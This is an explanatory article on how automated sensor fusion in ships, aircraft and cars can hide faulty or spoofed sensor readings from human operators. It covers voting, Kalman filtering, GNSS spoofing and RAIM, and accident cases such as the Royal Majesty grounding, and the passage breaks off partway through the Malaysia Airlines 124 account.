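# Human detection of faults hidden by automated sensor fusion in safety-critical systems

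## What is sensor fusion, and when does it hide a fault?

Sensor fusion combines readings from several sensors into one estimate of the state of a vehicle, an industrial process or its surroundings. A ship's navigation system combines satellite positions with the compass heading and the speed through the water. A driver-assistance system in a car combines cameras with radar. Operators (the pilots, deck officers, drivers and controllers who supervise such systems) mostly see the combined result, such as one position on the chart, one airspeed, or one track for each nearby ship or aircraft. The individual sensor readings are often on another page of the display or not shown at all.

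Fusion suppresses most sensor errors before anyone has to deal with them. It can also hide a faulty or spoofed sensor from the people supervising the system, because it outputs a single plausible number that doesn't show the bad reading behind it.

### Why vehicles and plants combine sensors

Every sensor has limits of range, field of view and resolution. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) adds that weather degrades sensors, calibration drifts with age and devices sometimes drop out. Different kinds of sensors can compensate for each other's weaknesses. Radar measures the distance to the car ahead well but its sideways position poorly, and a camera does the reverse, so together they locate the car in both directions. On a wheeled robot, wheel sensors maintain the position estimate where tall buildings block satellite signals, and satellite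 positioning corrects it after the wheels slip. Process plants combine sensors for the same reason. *Pipeline Leak Detection Systems and Data Fusion* (2019), a survey of pipeline monitoring, distinguishes complementary data, which together cover more than any one sensor can, from redundant data, which raise confidence in a single quantity.

Redundancy also reduces noise. Suppose that two sensors measure the same position along a track and give readings z₁ and z₂, with independent, bell-shaped random errors of standard deviation σ₁ and σ₂. With no other information, the best combined estimate x and its standard deviation σ are:

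x = (σ₂² z₁ + σ₁² z₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

σ² = σ₁² σ₂² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

Fusing two sensors with errors of 3 m and 4 m gives a combined error of 2.4 m, smaller than either. The better sensor gets 64% of the weight and the other gets 36%.

If the weaker sensor develops a fault that makes its reading wrong by 50 m, the estimate moves by 18 m. The calculated uncertainty stays at 2.4 m, because the second formula uses only the assumed quality of the sensors, not their readings. An operator would see a position that is 18 m wrong with a stated precision of 2.4 m. Practical systems therefore use voting and filtering to compare the readings as they combine them, and discount those that fit badly.

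Showing operators all the raw data instead can make their task harder. Gertman (2009), in *Human Factors and Data Fusion as Part of Control Systems Resilience*, describes research on remotely driven robots. Some interfaces spread video, map and range data over several windows, so users had to combine the data mentally. With a single combined view, users drove the robots faster and had fewer collisions. Yet Gertman also warns that fused data can obscure the status of important parameters. Both effects arise because operators no longer have to reconcile the sources themselves. This saves them work, but it can also keep them from seeing a disagreement between sources, which is often the only early symptom of a fault.

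### Errors, faults and failures

An error is the gap between a measured value and the true one. The International Federation of Automatic Control's *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management* defines a fault as a deviation of some property of a system beyond what is acceptable or usual. A failure is the permanent loss of the ability to perform a required function. The OPC Foundation's *Common terms and definitions*, a glossary for industrial communication, also counts operation in any way other than the required one as a failure. A probe that keeps sending the same wrong airspeed has failed in this wider sense, even though it is still running.

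The narrower usage is useful because it identifies a period between the fault and the failure. According to the engineering glossary *terms of references*, a fault-tolerant control system has to act during this period. While it succeeds, the operator's display may show no change.

A hidden fault is a sensor error or deception that affects the combined estimate, or removes a safety margin, without any clear sign to the operator. Both people and automatic checks look for such faults by comparing a reading with either of two kinds of thing.

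One is the system's own prediction of what the sensor will report. The difference between the report and the prediction is called the residual, or the innovation in Gammelli and colleagues' terminology. A ship making 12 knots should be about 370 m further on after a minute. If the satellite receiver puts it 380 m further on, the residual is 10 m, which is no cause for concern. A residual of 400 m needs an explanation, but it does not show what is wrong. The receiver may be wrong, or the prediction may have started from a wrong speed.

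The other is an independent reference, a source of information that does not use the suspect sensor's data or fail in the same way. Two chart displays fed by one satellite receiver cannot check each other, because they will agree even when the receiver is wrong. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant is a simple example, though it did not involve sensor fusion. A relief valve had stuck open, but its light on the control panel was off, and the operators took that to mean the valve was closed. *Your lying virtual eyes*, an essay on the blog Surfing Complexity, recounts that the light showed only whether the valve's solenoid had power. A temperature sensor in the pipe downstream did not depend on that circuit and was reading higher than normal. But it was not among the instruments meant for use after an incident, its display was behind a seven-foot panel, and nobody had trained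 the operators to consult it. The operators took several hours to diagnose the stuck valve.

### Four cases

The easiest sensor fault for an operator to notice is a sensor that stops working. When a kitchen thermometer's battery runs out, the screen goes blank, and the cook knows there is no reading.

A system can also flag a sensor's error. For example, a home blood-pressure monitor that picks up arm movement may show an error symbol instead of a result, so the user has to measure again. Losing a reading can be far more serious in a cockpit, but the crew at least has a warning that something is wrong.

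A wrong sensor is harder to deal with when nothing flags it. A thermostat hung above a warm lamp may read 21 °C in a room that is at 16 °C. The heating stays off, and the display shows an ordinary number. The resident can tell something is wrong because they feel cold, which doesn't depend on the thermostat. Operators in control rooms and on ships' bridges seldom have an independent reference that is so hard to ignore.

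In the remaining case, the system tolerates a fault correctly but never reports it. A phone can work out its position from satellites, Wi-Fi networks and mobile masts. If its satellite receiver breaks, the position on the map stays roughly right in town, where there is plenty of Wi-Fi, but the phone has fewer sources to fall back on. The owner doesn't find out until they are somewhere like a mountain, where the remaining sources can't locate the phone accurately.

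Gammelli and colleagues describe an automotive example. In a storm, a car's camera measurements intermittently fail their residual test, so the software gives the camera less weight and relies more on the radar. When the rain clears, the software raises the camera's weight again. The planning software receives an accurate estimate of the uncertainty throughout. Whether the driver learns that the car is relying mainly on one sensor depends on what the designers chose to display.

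Safety engineers have terms for lost margins of this kind. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* repeats the definition of a latent fault from ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard. It is a fault that no safety mechanism detects and the driver does not perceive within a set interval, and that does harm only in combination with another fault. In US aviation law, *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* defines a significant latent failure as one that would become hazardous or catastrophic in combination with one or more other failures or events. "Hidden fault" is broader because it also covers an unflagged error that is already misleading the operator.

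Some systems are designed to report the faults they tolerate. In the farm-vehicle system described in *Distributed Multi-Level Supervision to Effectively Monitor the Operations of a Fleet*, each autonomous vehicle sends its alarms to the level above even when it has repaired the fault itself, because a low-risk alarm can matter in combination with others. That level is software, which can sort through far more minor alarms than a crew can.

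### Faults, weather and deception

The cause of a wrong reading determines which other readings are still good. Ordinary faults, such as a worn part or a drifting calibration, tend to affect one device at a time. If two sensors each go wrong on one trip in a thousand, independently of each other, both will be wrong on about one trip in a million, so comparing them is a strong check.

Extra sensors of the same type give little protection when the environment degrades all of them at once. Fog dims every camera on a car, even though each camera is in working order. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice crystals probably blocked the airspeed probes, and all three airspeed indications in the cockpit dropped to impossibly low values. The autopilot disconnected and alarms sounded, so the crew had a warning, but the extra probes had given no protection. Mixing sensor types helps more, since radar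 generally copes with fog, rain and snow better than lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

Jamming drowns a radio signal in noise, so the receiver loses the signal. It is usually deliberate, but for the operator it resembles bad weather, because every receiver in the area that uses the signal may lose it at the same time. Software can detect this loss comparatively easily.

Deception differs from accidental failure because somebody chooses the error. Spoofing means sending false signals that a receiver accepts as real, and a careful attacker can pick values that agree with the system's predictions and change them slowly. Failure rates from past service are a poor guide to the risk of such attacks. Gertman considers plants in which an attacker has corrupted the data stream or misled operators about the process, and cautions that precise control algorithms may then be ineffective.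 Engineers use much the same tools against faults and cyber-attacks. IFAC's SAFEPROCESS committee covers both, and its methods include residuals. These tools work only if the false data leave a residual large enough to notice.

### The operator as supervisor

In most of these systems the automation acts and a person monitors it, an arrangement engineers call supervisory control. The National Research Council's *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* defines it as the human activity of initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. A familiar small example is the home thermostat, which maintains the temperature a resident sets. The council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) mentions the thermostat as an early type of controller.

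Under a strict definition of supervisory control, the computer must control the process itself for at least part of the time. *Supervisory Control* (2014), an article on an engineering blog, gives a looser definition that also includes computers that substantially transform measured data to produce "integrated summary displays". Sensor fusion fits this looser definition. A deck officer who steers by hand from a fused chart position is therefore supervising the computer's position estimate, and steering by hand does not correct that estimate if it is wrong.

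The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) lists six parts of supervision: planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning from experience. Once a fault has begun, the most important are noticing it (monitoring), diagnosing it and acting on it (intervening). An officer might notice that the radar distance to a headland disagrees with the chart, then diagnose the fault by working out whether the satellite position, the radar or the identification of the headland is wrong. Acting might mean slowing down and navigating by radar. At 12 knots, a ship reaches a shoal two nautical miles ahead in ten minutes, so an officer who takes eight minutes to notice the fault has two left to diagnose it and act.

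*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the classic account of why this job is hard. It is mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft. Bainbridge observed that designers automate what they can and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks they could not automate, usually monitoring the system and taking over when it goes wrong. She identified problems with both.

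Operators can miss faults because even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Later research on automation complacency extended this finding. If alarms are used to alert operators, somebody still has to notice when the alarm system itself is not working. Making operators write a log does not solve the problem, since people can copy down numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also "camouflage" a developing failure by correcting for its effects, so that no trend appears until the process is beyond control. Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously.

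Diagnosis depends on a current mental picture of the process, which takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A supervisor who has to step in suddenly does not have that time. Acting depends on manual skills that deteriorate without use, and the process is likely to need unusual handling when the supervisor takes over. According to the more recent paper *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, operators whose automation fails may similarly struggle to understand the source of the problem and choose the right response.

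The automatic checks in sensor fusion remove the faults that are easy to recognize, such as a dead signal, a sudden jump or an impossible value. The operator has to catch the faults that the checks missed, which got through because they resembled good readings. Better checks make these faults rarer, which gives the operator less practice at catching them, and probably also make the remaining ones more convincing.

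Bainbridge made a similar argument about decisions. If a computer does a job because human judgment is not adequate for it, a human monitor has no good basis for accepting or rejecting the computer's answers, and she called the monitor's task "impossible". For sensor fusion this is too strong in one respect, because operators can use information that the computer does not have. A deck officer can take a bearing on a lighthouse and check it against the chart without having to outperform the fusion software. On the open ocean in the dark, with a single satellite receiver, the officer may have nothing to compare, and Bainbridge's conclusion is then hard to dispute. Surfing Complexity argues that people are still better equipped than automation to deal with sensor problems, since nobody seems able to build automation that handles every kind, but accepts that in a fast-moving emergency they may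 not work out what is happening in time.

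## How does combining sensors make a wrong reading disappear?

Combining sensors can make a wrong reading disappear in five ways. Voting can exclude the only sensor that is right, and filtering can absorb an error that grows slowly. A system can switch to a poorer source, or use up its spare sensors, with no clear sign to the operator. One wrong input can also reach several displays, which then agree. Most of these are side effects of methods that work well against ordinary faults.

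### Voting and mid-value selection

Suppose an aircraft's three airspeed sensors read 250, 252 and 180 knots. Their average is 227 knots, so a single bad sensor has made the result wrong by more than 20 knots. Voting avoids this. In majority voting, the computer keeps the readings that agree within a set tolerance and ignores the rest. In mid-value selection, it puts the three readings in order and uses the middle one, here 250 knots. However wrong the third sensor is, it cannot push the middle value outside the range of the two good readings. The software usually also compares each sensor with the selected value and stops using any sensor that differs by too much for too long.

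The same rules give the wrong answer when two sensors fail in the same way. If two sensors are stuck at 180 and 182 knots and the third correctly reads 250, the middle value is 182 and the majority is the faulty pair. The software then stops using the correct sensor because its reading differs from the other two. The remaining readings agree, so nothing looks wrong. This happened on an Airbus A321 in 2014, when two of the three sensors that measure the wing's angle to the airflow stuck. According to Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014*, the flight computer disregarded the third, working sensor because its program treated two similar values as correct.

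Two of three sensors would very rarely agree on a wrong value if sensors failed independently. If each sensor goes wrong on one trip in a thousand, at least two will be wrong on about three trips in a million, and their wrong values would still have to match. But if a shared cause, such as ice or a maintenance mistake, affects two sensors on one trip in 100,000, that is more than three times as often as two independent failures, and a shared cause also tends to produce similar errors. AIN's *A320 Accident Crew Did Not Notice Jammed AOA Probes* (2010) reports that two probes on an Airbus A320 took in water during the same rinsing, when they were badly protected. The water froze at altitude before the aircraft crashed near Perpignan in 2008.

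### How a Kalman filter absorbs a slow error

Voting compares sensors that measure the same thing at the same moment. Navigation systems also have to combine different kinds of sensor over time, and many use a Kalman filter. A common pairing is GNSS with an inertial unit, which contains gyroscopes and accelerometers. The inertial unit works out its position by adding up its own movements from a known starting point. Small errors add up too, so the inertial position gradually becomes less accurate. The FAA's *Air Navigation*, a chapter of the US aviation regulator's manual for pilots, calls this drift. GNSS positions do not drift, but each one is noisy, and the signal can be lost or falsified.

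In the example below, the filter uses GNSS to estimate how far the inertial position has drifted. The system then subtracts that estimate from the inertial position and displays the result. To keep the mathematics simple, the example covers movement in one direction only. The symbols are:

- x, the estimated inertial error, and P, its variance (the square of its standard deviation)
- z, the latest measurement of that error, which is the inertial position minus the GNSS position
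- R, the variance of the measurement noise
- Q, the amount by which the uncertainty about the inertial error grows each second, also as a variance

Every second the filter goes through four steps:

1. Prediction: x⁻ = xₖ₋₁ and P⁻ = Pₖ₋₁ + Q. The inertial error should be about what it was a second ago, with slightly more uncertainty.
2. Residual: r = z − x⁻. Its expected variance is S = P⁻ + R.
3. Gain: K = P⁻ / S. This is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight the new measurement gets.
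4. Update: xₖ = x⁻ + K r and Pₖ = (1 − K) P⁻.

This is the same kind of weighted average as in the earlier example of two position sensors, with the prediction replacing one sensor. With a gain of 0.1, the new estimate is 90% prediction and 10% measurement.

Before the update, the software can test the residual. In a healthy system the residuals scatter around zero with standard deviation √S, and 99.9% of them fall within 3.29 √S of zero. The software rejects a measurement whose residual is outside this range. *Kalman Filter Innovation-Based Optimal Integrity Monitoring Against Unknown Bias in Time Updates* (Nam, Min and colleagues, 2026) reviews a monitor of this type. The monitor needs little extra computing because the filter already calculates the residual.

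If the gain is 0.1 and the measurement noise is 5 m (R = 25 m²), the gain formula gives P⁻ = 2.8 m² and S = 27.8 m². The residual's standard deviation is therefore about 5.3 m, and the alarm threshold is about 17 m. After each update, the filter's calculated uncertainty in its estimate (√P) is about 1.6 m.

If the GNSS position jumps by 100 m, the residual is also about 100 m, nearly six times the threshold, so the software rejects the reading at once. Without the test, the filter would move the displayed position gradually, by 10 m in the first second and by 65 m within ten seconds.

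A slow error, by contrast, can pull the displayed position along with it. Suppose the inertial position is exactly right, but the GNSS position begins to slide east at 0.2 m/s. The inertial position then appears to be drifting west, so the filter "corrects" the displayed position by moving it east. At first the residual grows because the filter lags behind. But each update removes 10% of the residual, which is 0.2 m once the residual reaches 2 m. The displayed position is then moving as fast as the false GNSS position, so the residual stops growing.

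| Time since the error began | GNSS error | Average residual | Error in the displayed position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 2 m | 1.3 m | 0.8 m |
| 1 minute | 12 m | 2.0 m | 10.2 m |
| 5 minutes | 60 m | 2.0 m | 58.2 m |
| 10 minutes | 120 m | 2.0 m | 118.2 m |

After ten minutes the displayed position is about 118 m wrong, while the filter's calculated uncertainty is still 1.6 m. The residual test hardly reacts, because the residuals still scatter by 5.3 m and their average has moved to only 2 m. About two in a thousand now exceed the threshold, instead of one in a thousand. Lowering the threshold to 2 m would not help, because about 70% of the residuals in a healthy system are larger than that.

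Filtering can also remove a sign that people would have noticed. INTERTANKO's *Jamming and Spoofing of Global Navigation Satellite Systems (GNSS)* (2025), guidance from an association of tanker owners, lists jumps in the ship's track among the first signs of interference. It also recommends "flywheel" algorithms that prevent the position from jumping. Both are sensible, but an officer whose system smooths out the jumps needs another sign of interference, such as an alert that the system is rejecting GNSS readings.

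### Whose drift is it?

Averaging the residuals would make a steady bias easier to detect, because it reduces the random noise but leaves the bias unchanged. The average of 600 residuals has a standard deviation of 5.3/√600, or about 0.2 m, so a bias of 2 m, about nine times as large, would stand out. The first 100 residuals would reveal it about half the time, by which time the displayed position would be only 18 m wrong. Some proposed detectors use similar averaging. *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026), a survey, describes a smartphone method that compares the average inertial and GNSS estimates over a chosen period.

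However, the average shows only that the GNSS and inertial positions are moving apart, not which of them is wrong. INTERTANKO says an unaided inertial unit on a ship could drift by up to one nautical mile an hour, and Honeywell Aerospace, which makes inertial systems, gives one to two miles an hour as typical for aircraft. One nautical mile an hour is about 0.5 m/s, more than twice the false drift in the example. An inertial unit drifting west at 0.2 m/s alongside a perfect GNSS receiver would produce the same residuals as the false GNSS position. In that case the filter's correction would be right, since the filter's purpose is to correct inertial drift.

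An alarm on the average residual would therefore go off in healthy systems. With 600 residuals, the 99.9% threshold for the average is about 0.7 m, and an inertial drift of only 250 m an hour is enough to exceed it. Designers can avoid these alarms by having the filter estimate the drift rate as well as the position error. But such a filter would also attribute the false 0.2 m/s to inertial drift, so the average residual would fall back towards zero and no longer reveal the fault.

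Integrity monitors often treat one source as sound. Nam and colleagues' monitor, for example, looks for faults in the inertial unit, and its calculations treat the current satellite measurements as fault-free. That is reasonable for its purpose, but the system cannot identify which source is drifting without an independent reference, such as a radar distance to a charted landmark.

False signals aimed at a moving aircraft are an important exception, because they have to match its real movements, including small ones caused by gusts of wind. The inertial unit senses those movements immediately, so any mismatch shows up in the residuals. Tanıl, Khanafseh and colleagues (2016), in *Kalman Filter-based INS Monitor to Detect GNSS Spoofers*, calculated the worst case for a Boeing 747 on its final approach. They found that a monitor of this type works unless the spoofer can track the aircraft with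 unrealistic accuracy and no delay. The protection is probably weaker for a ship in calm water, which makes fewer sudden movements. It does not apply to a slow fault in the GNSS receiver, because the signals still follow the vehicle's real movements, with only the slow error added.

Results from recent tests of inertial monitors vary widely. In *Mitigating GPS Spoofing Threats with Honeywell GPS-Aided Inertial Systems* (2025), Honeywell engineers simulated flights at 380 locations, using the error characteristics of small, chip-based inertial sensors. The monitor tests the residuals repeatedly, leaving out a different satellite each time. If every test still leaves an unreasonable residual, more than one satellite signal must be wrong, which suggests spoofing. The system then stops using GNSS and relies on the inertial unit.

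The monitor reliably caught a sudden position offset of 0.3 nautical miles, or about 560 m. For a false speed, the offset had to be about 50 m/s before Honeywell could claim that the monitor met the 99% success criterion. An offset of that size puts the false position 15 km from the true one after five minutes. When the false trajectory accelerated away from the true one, the success rate in the full set of trials was 93%. The engineers note that some smaller speed offsets are detectable, depending on their direction and timing, and that better monitoring could improve the results.

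By contrast, a monitor described in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026), which smooths the residuals over time, detected much slower errors in simulated drones. It detected all 20 attacks at each of four rates between 2 and 20 cm/s, the fastest of which is the rate in the worked example. In another test, it detected all ten attacks at 1 cm/s but only one of ten at 0.5 cm/s. That last result is no better than chance, because the monitor also raised a false alarm in one of ten runs without an attack. Errors that slow are often harmless, since 0.5 cm/s adds only 3 m in ten minutes, but they can matter on a long voyage.

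The two results conflict less than they seem to because the tests differed. Honeywell's criteria covered detecting the false data, rejecting it and recovering afterwards, and its simulations randomized the quality of the sensors. The drone test measured only detection, and its researchers set the threshold using clean runs of the same simulation. A real operator does not have such a good record of normal residuals. A false alarm on one flight in ten would also soon make crews ignore the monitor.

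Other researchers also find that slow errors are harder to detect. In *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols*, Elfar, Zhu and colleagues note that redundancy checks on drones catch aggressive deviations but can miss small, incremental ones. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) makes a similar point about cars, where a fused system may accept false positions that fit its assumptions about how the car moves.

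### Silent fallback

When many aircraft systems lose or reject a source, they can "coast" on the inertial unit for a while. The Honeywell engineers consider it an important advantage that the aircraft then loses no function. The position still appears as before, but it becomes less accurate. At a drift of one nautical mile an hour, it could be off by half a nautical mile after 30 minutes. The system widens its calculated error limits as it coasts, but a crew that looks only at the position will not see this.

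On ships, some electronic chart displays switch automatically to dead reckoning or an estimated position when the GNSS signal fails, according to INTERTANKO. Dead reckoning calculates the position from the last known fix, the heading, the speed and the time elapsed. It does not account for unmeasured currents. A 2-knot current across the ship's course would put the position off by one nautical mile after half an hour, yet the ship's symbol would keep moving smoothly across the chart.

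An alert should sound when the satellite position fails and this fallback begins. In practice, the fallback can still be silent if an officer acknowledges the alert without acting on it, or mutes it because there have been too many alarms. INTERTANKO warns against both. Other equipment can also fail to detect the switch. Before the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground in 1995, its autopilot kept accepting dead-reckoned positions as if they came from satellites.

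### Using up the spares

Losing a spare sensor may not change the displayed value, so the loss is easy to miss. With three sensors of the same type, software can identify a single one that is wrong. With two, it can detect a disagreement but has no majority to show which sensor is wrong, and with one, it has no other reading to compare against.

An undetected sensor failure can greatly reduce safety. Suppose again that each sensor fails on one trip in a thousand. An aircraft that starts a trip with three good sensors loses two of them on about three trips in a million. If one sensor has already failed and nobody knows, the failure of either remaining sensor also leaves only one good sensor, which happens on about two trips in a thousand. The risk is more than 600 times as high, even though every reading on the display is still correct when the trip begins. Regular testing limits the danger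 only if it is frequent enough, because the higher risk remains on every trip until somebody finds the first failure.

The number of remaining spares also affects what happens when the crew intervenes. On the A321 in 2014, the flight control system had already rejected one of its three air data units. When the crew turned off another, the system switched to a mode with fewer automatic protections, according to the investigation as quoted in *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014*. The switch helped on this flight because it disabled a protection that was acting on false data, but such a change could easily surprise a crew that believes all three units are in use.

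### Common-source error

Comparing two chart displays that use the same GNSS feed cannot reveal an error in that feed. Suppose the feed has an error e, and the displays add small errors of their own, a and b. The first display shows the true position plus e + a, and the second shows the true position plus e + b. The difference between them is a − b, so e cancels out whether it is 2 m or 2 km.

Shared feeds are common on ships. INTERTANKO warns that false signals can send the wrong position and speed to both the primary and the secondary chart display. It also lists the gyrocompass, autopilot, radar and AIS (the system ships use to broadcast their positions) among the equipment that a GNSS failure can affect. Some of this equipment relies on GNSS even though its own sensors make it seem independent. A gyrocompass finds north by itself, for example, but many models correct their readings using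 the ship's latitude and speed from GNSS. A radar distance to a headland remains independent because the radar measures it directly.

Aircraft have the same problem on a larger scale. *GNSS Spoofing Detection in Aviation* (2026), a paper from the aircraft-tracking company Aireon, cites a finding by the flight operations group OPSGROUP that more than a dozen aircraft systems rely on GNSS data. According to the GPS Spoofing Workgroup's 2024 guidance for crews, removing GPS from the flight management system keeps false values out of that system's position, but not out of the terrain warning system or the weather radar. A terrain warning that seems to confirm a wrong position may therefore be based on the same false GPS data.

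Sources disagree about whether inertial systems count as independent. *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* (2025) describes an inertial reference system that accumulates errors when it receives false positions. Honeywell Aerospace, a manufacturer of these systems, says in *Inertial Reference Systems GPS Spoofing Honeywell Sets the Record Straight* that spoofing in flight does not affect inertial data.

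Much of the disagreement probably arises because these systems provide two kinds of output. The pure inertial position uses only the unit's own sensors once it has a starting point. The hybrid position combines those sensors with GPS, so comparing it with a GPS position is not a fully independent check. Honeywell's statement is about the pure inertial data. The workgroup advises crews to deselect the hybrid mode when preparing for spoofing, which suggests that it does not consider the hybrid position a safe reference.

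### Why consistent false signals can pass RAIM

GPS receivers in aircraft compare satellite signals with each other, a check called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). A receiver needs four satellites to work out its position because it has four unknowns: three coordinates and the error of its own clock. With a fifth satellite, it can check whether all five signals fit a single position and warn the pilot if they do not. With a sixth, it can also identify one bad satellite and exclude it. According to the FAA, an altimeter reading can replace one of the satellites in either case. This onboard check matters because ground controllers may take up to two hours to detect and correct a faulty satellite.

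*Advanced RAIM*, a textbook chapter, explains the principle with two measurements of a position along a line. Each normally has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the measurements are 0 and 10, the best estimate is their average, 5, but they differ by far more than normal errors would explain. To detect this, the receiver divides the difference by √2, which gives about 7. In a healthy system this number would also have a standard deviation of 1, so a value of 7 is almost impossible, and the receiver should raise an alarm.

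Suppose the true position is 0 and the same false offset of 10 affects both measurements, so they read 10.3 and 9.8. The estimate is about 10, which is badly wrong, but the test gives only −0.35. As with the two chart displays, the shared error cancels out in the test. In a real receiver, a change of position alters the distance to each satellite by a different amount, so even unequal errors cancel out if they match the pattern that a real change of position would produce.

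Accidental faults rarely match that pattern. Satellite clocks usually fail one at a time, and RAIM detects single failures well. Spoofed signals can match the pattern, and the Honeywell engineers state that RAIM alone cannot detect false signals that are consistent with each other. RAIM may still detect false signals that are badly matched, or a mixture of real and false ones.

Equipment not meant to interfere with GPS can still defeat RAIM, the receiver's check that its satellite signals are consistent. Maintenance crews use devices that re-transmit GPS signals, and the FAA reports that faulty or misused ones have disrupted aircraft receivers. It warns that this could put wrong positions on flight displays without any warning flag. The FAA calls RAIM only partially effective against such disruption and adds that air traffic control may be the only means of identifying the problem. Marine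 receivers with RAIM can show the status "safe" when alternative positions from different satellites agree within a chosen margin, but those positions can agree and still be wrong.

Newer versions of RAIM also compare satellite systems, such as the American GPS and the European Galileo. The receiver calculates one position from all the satellites and others without the suspect ones, then compares the results. This can reveal a fault that affects the whole of GPS, if Galileo is working properly. *Advanced RAIM* treats simultaneous faults across different satellite systems as unlikely enough to ignore in aviation. That is reasonable for accidental faults, but not for deliberate interference, which INTERTANKO says can affect all the systems because they use similar frequencies.

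## Which accidents show crews misled by combined sensor data?

Official investigations cover four civil cases in detail. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground in 1995, a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 suddenly climbed without pilot input in 2005, and a pair of sensors froze on each of two Airbus flights, in 2008 and 2014. Nobody on the ship or on the 2008 Airbus discovered the fault in time. The other two crews soon noticed something was wrong and landed safely, but at first could not tell which data to distrust. Air defence crews who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 and 2024 had a related problem, because their displays showed real aircraft with a wrong or missing identity.

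### Royal Majesty, 1995

The *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston at midday on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. Within about an hour, its GPS antenna cable separated from its connector. *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, describes the cable as running unprotected across the roof of the bridge, where someone could trip over it. The GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, so nothing corrected for the wind and sea, which pushed the ship west-southwest at an average of about half a knot. Some 33 hours later, it ran onto a shoal near Nantucket, 17 nautical miles from where the officers thought they were. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

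The autopilot accepted the dead-reckoned positions because its manufacturer and the GPS receiver's had made different assumptions about how a receiver would signal a failure. The receiver marked the positions as invalid, and Raytheon, which made it, assumed that any connected equipment would read the mark. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, had not programmed it to do so. Its designers expected a failed receiver to send blanks or a frozen position. The industry's data standard did not resolve the difference, because it had no code for a receiver in dead-reckoning mode.

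The autopilot also checked the GPS position against its own dead-reckoned position and sounded a loud alarm if they differed by more than 200 m. But both positions were now calculated from the same heading and speed, so they agreed. Separate inputs would probably not have helped much, because the autopilot restarted its calculation from each GPS position it accepted. A drift of half a knot would therefore not have built up to 200 m. Like the residual test in the Kalman filter example, the check was suited to sudden jumps.

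The officers' main console showed a radar map with the ship on its planned track. The GPS receiver was in the chart room behind them, and its small screen showed "SOL" and "DR", meaning it had no satellite position and was using dead reckoning. When the mode changed, the receiver had chirped for one second, like a wristwatch alarm, and the installer had not connected the louder external alarm. The officers knew what the letters meant. They read coordinates from the same screen every hour to plot the ship's position by hand, but all of them testified that they had not seen the letters.

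The officers' earlier experience helps explain this. When the GPS signal was unreliable on previous voyages, the radar map had jumped about and the autopilot's alarm had usually sounded, so they had come to rely on the alarm instead of checking the receiver. The NTSB calls this a primary/backup inversion, a term from the researchers Wiener and Curry for using a backup warning in place of the main indication. The hourly plotting did not help either, because the coordinates came from the GPS receiver that had lost its satellites.

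The ship's best independent reference was a working receiver for Loran-C, a radio navigation system with transmitters on land. The second officer regarded it as a spare in case the GPS failed. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two systems at 17:00 and 18:00 on 10 June and found their positions about a mile apart. If the drift was steady, the gap would have been about 14 miles by then. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

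The crew also missed several cues outside the ship. At about 18:45 the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the first buoy of the shipping lane to Boston. Glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye. It was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck about 15 miles west-southwest of the expected one. The ship was off course by roughly the same distance, so the wrong buoy appeared at the expected time and place. The chief officer told the master that they had passed the buoy, without mentioning that he had not confirmed it by sight.

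The second officer, who had the next watch, never saw the second buoy. He told the master he had, because the GPS showed the ship on track and he thought the radar might have missed the buoy. From about 20:30 the lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights, and later blue and white water ahead. The second officer acknowledged each report but did nothing, and nobody told the master about the lights. The depth alarm might have sounded up to 40 minutes before the grounding, but it was still set to zero, its harbour setting.

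At about 22:20 the ship suddenly veered, and the master ran to the bridge. He switched on the second radar at a longer range and saw that Nantucket was less than ten miles away. He ordered the helmsman to turn hard to the right, but the ship grounded before the helmsman could respond. The master had the GPS and Loran-C positions checked only after the grounding, and he realized that the GPS position was off by at least 15 miles.

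### Malaysia Airlines 124, 2005

The fault behind the Malaysia Airlines incident was four years old, whereas the one on the *Royal Majesty* had been hidden for a day and a half. A central unit in the Boeing 777 measures the aircraft's motion with six accelerometers and six gyroscopes, so that the unit can keep working when some of them fail. One accelerometer failed in June 2001 and began to produce falsely high values. The unit's software excluded it, according to *In-flight upset event* (2007), a report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB).

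The failure produced a maintenance message for ground staff but no message for pilots. Replacing the unit was optional, and Boeing told the ATSB that airlines made that decision on economic grounds, not safety grounds, because only an "extra" component had been lost. Neither the airline nor Boeing knew that the software had an error that kept it from checking the stored record of the failed accelerometer after the unit was turned off and on again.

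On 1 August 2005, as Flight 124 climbed out of Perth, a second accelerometer failed. The software correctly excluded it but resumed using the first, which had failed earlier. The unit then sent false accelerations, marked as valid, to the autopilot and the flight control computers. The nose rose to about 18 degrees, and the aircraft climbed from 36,500 feet to more than 41,000. Its airspeed fell from 270 knots to 158, and the stall warning activated.

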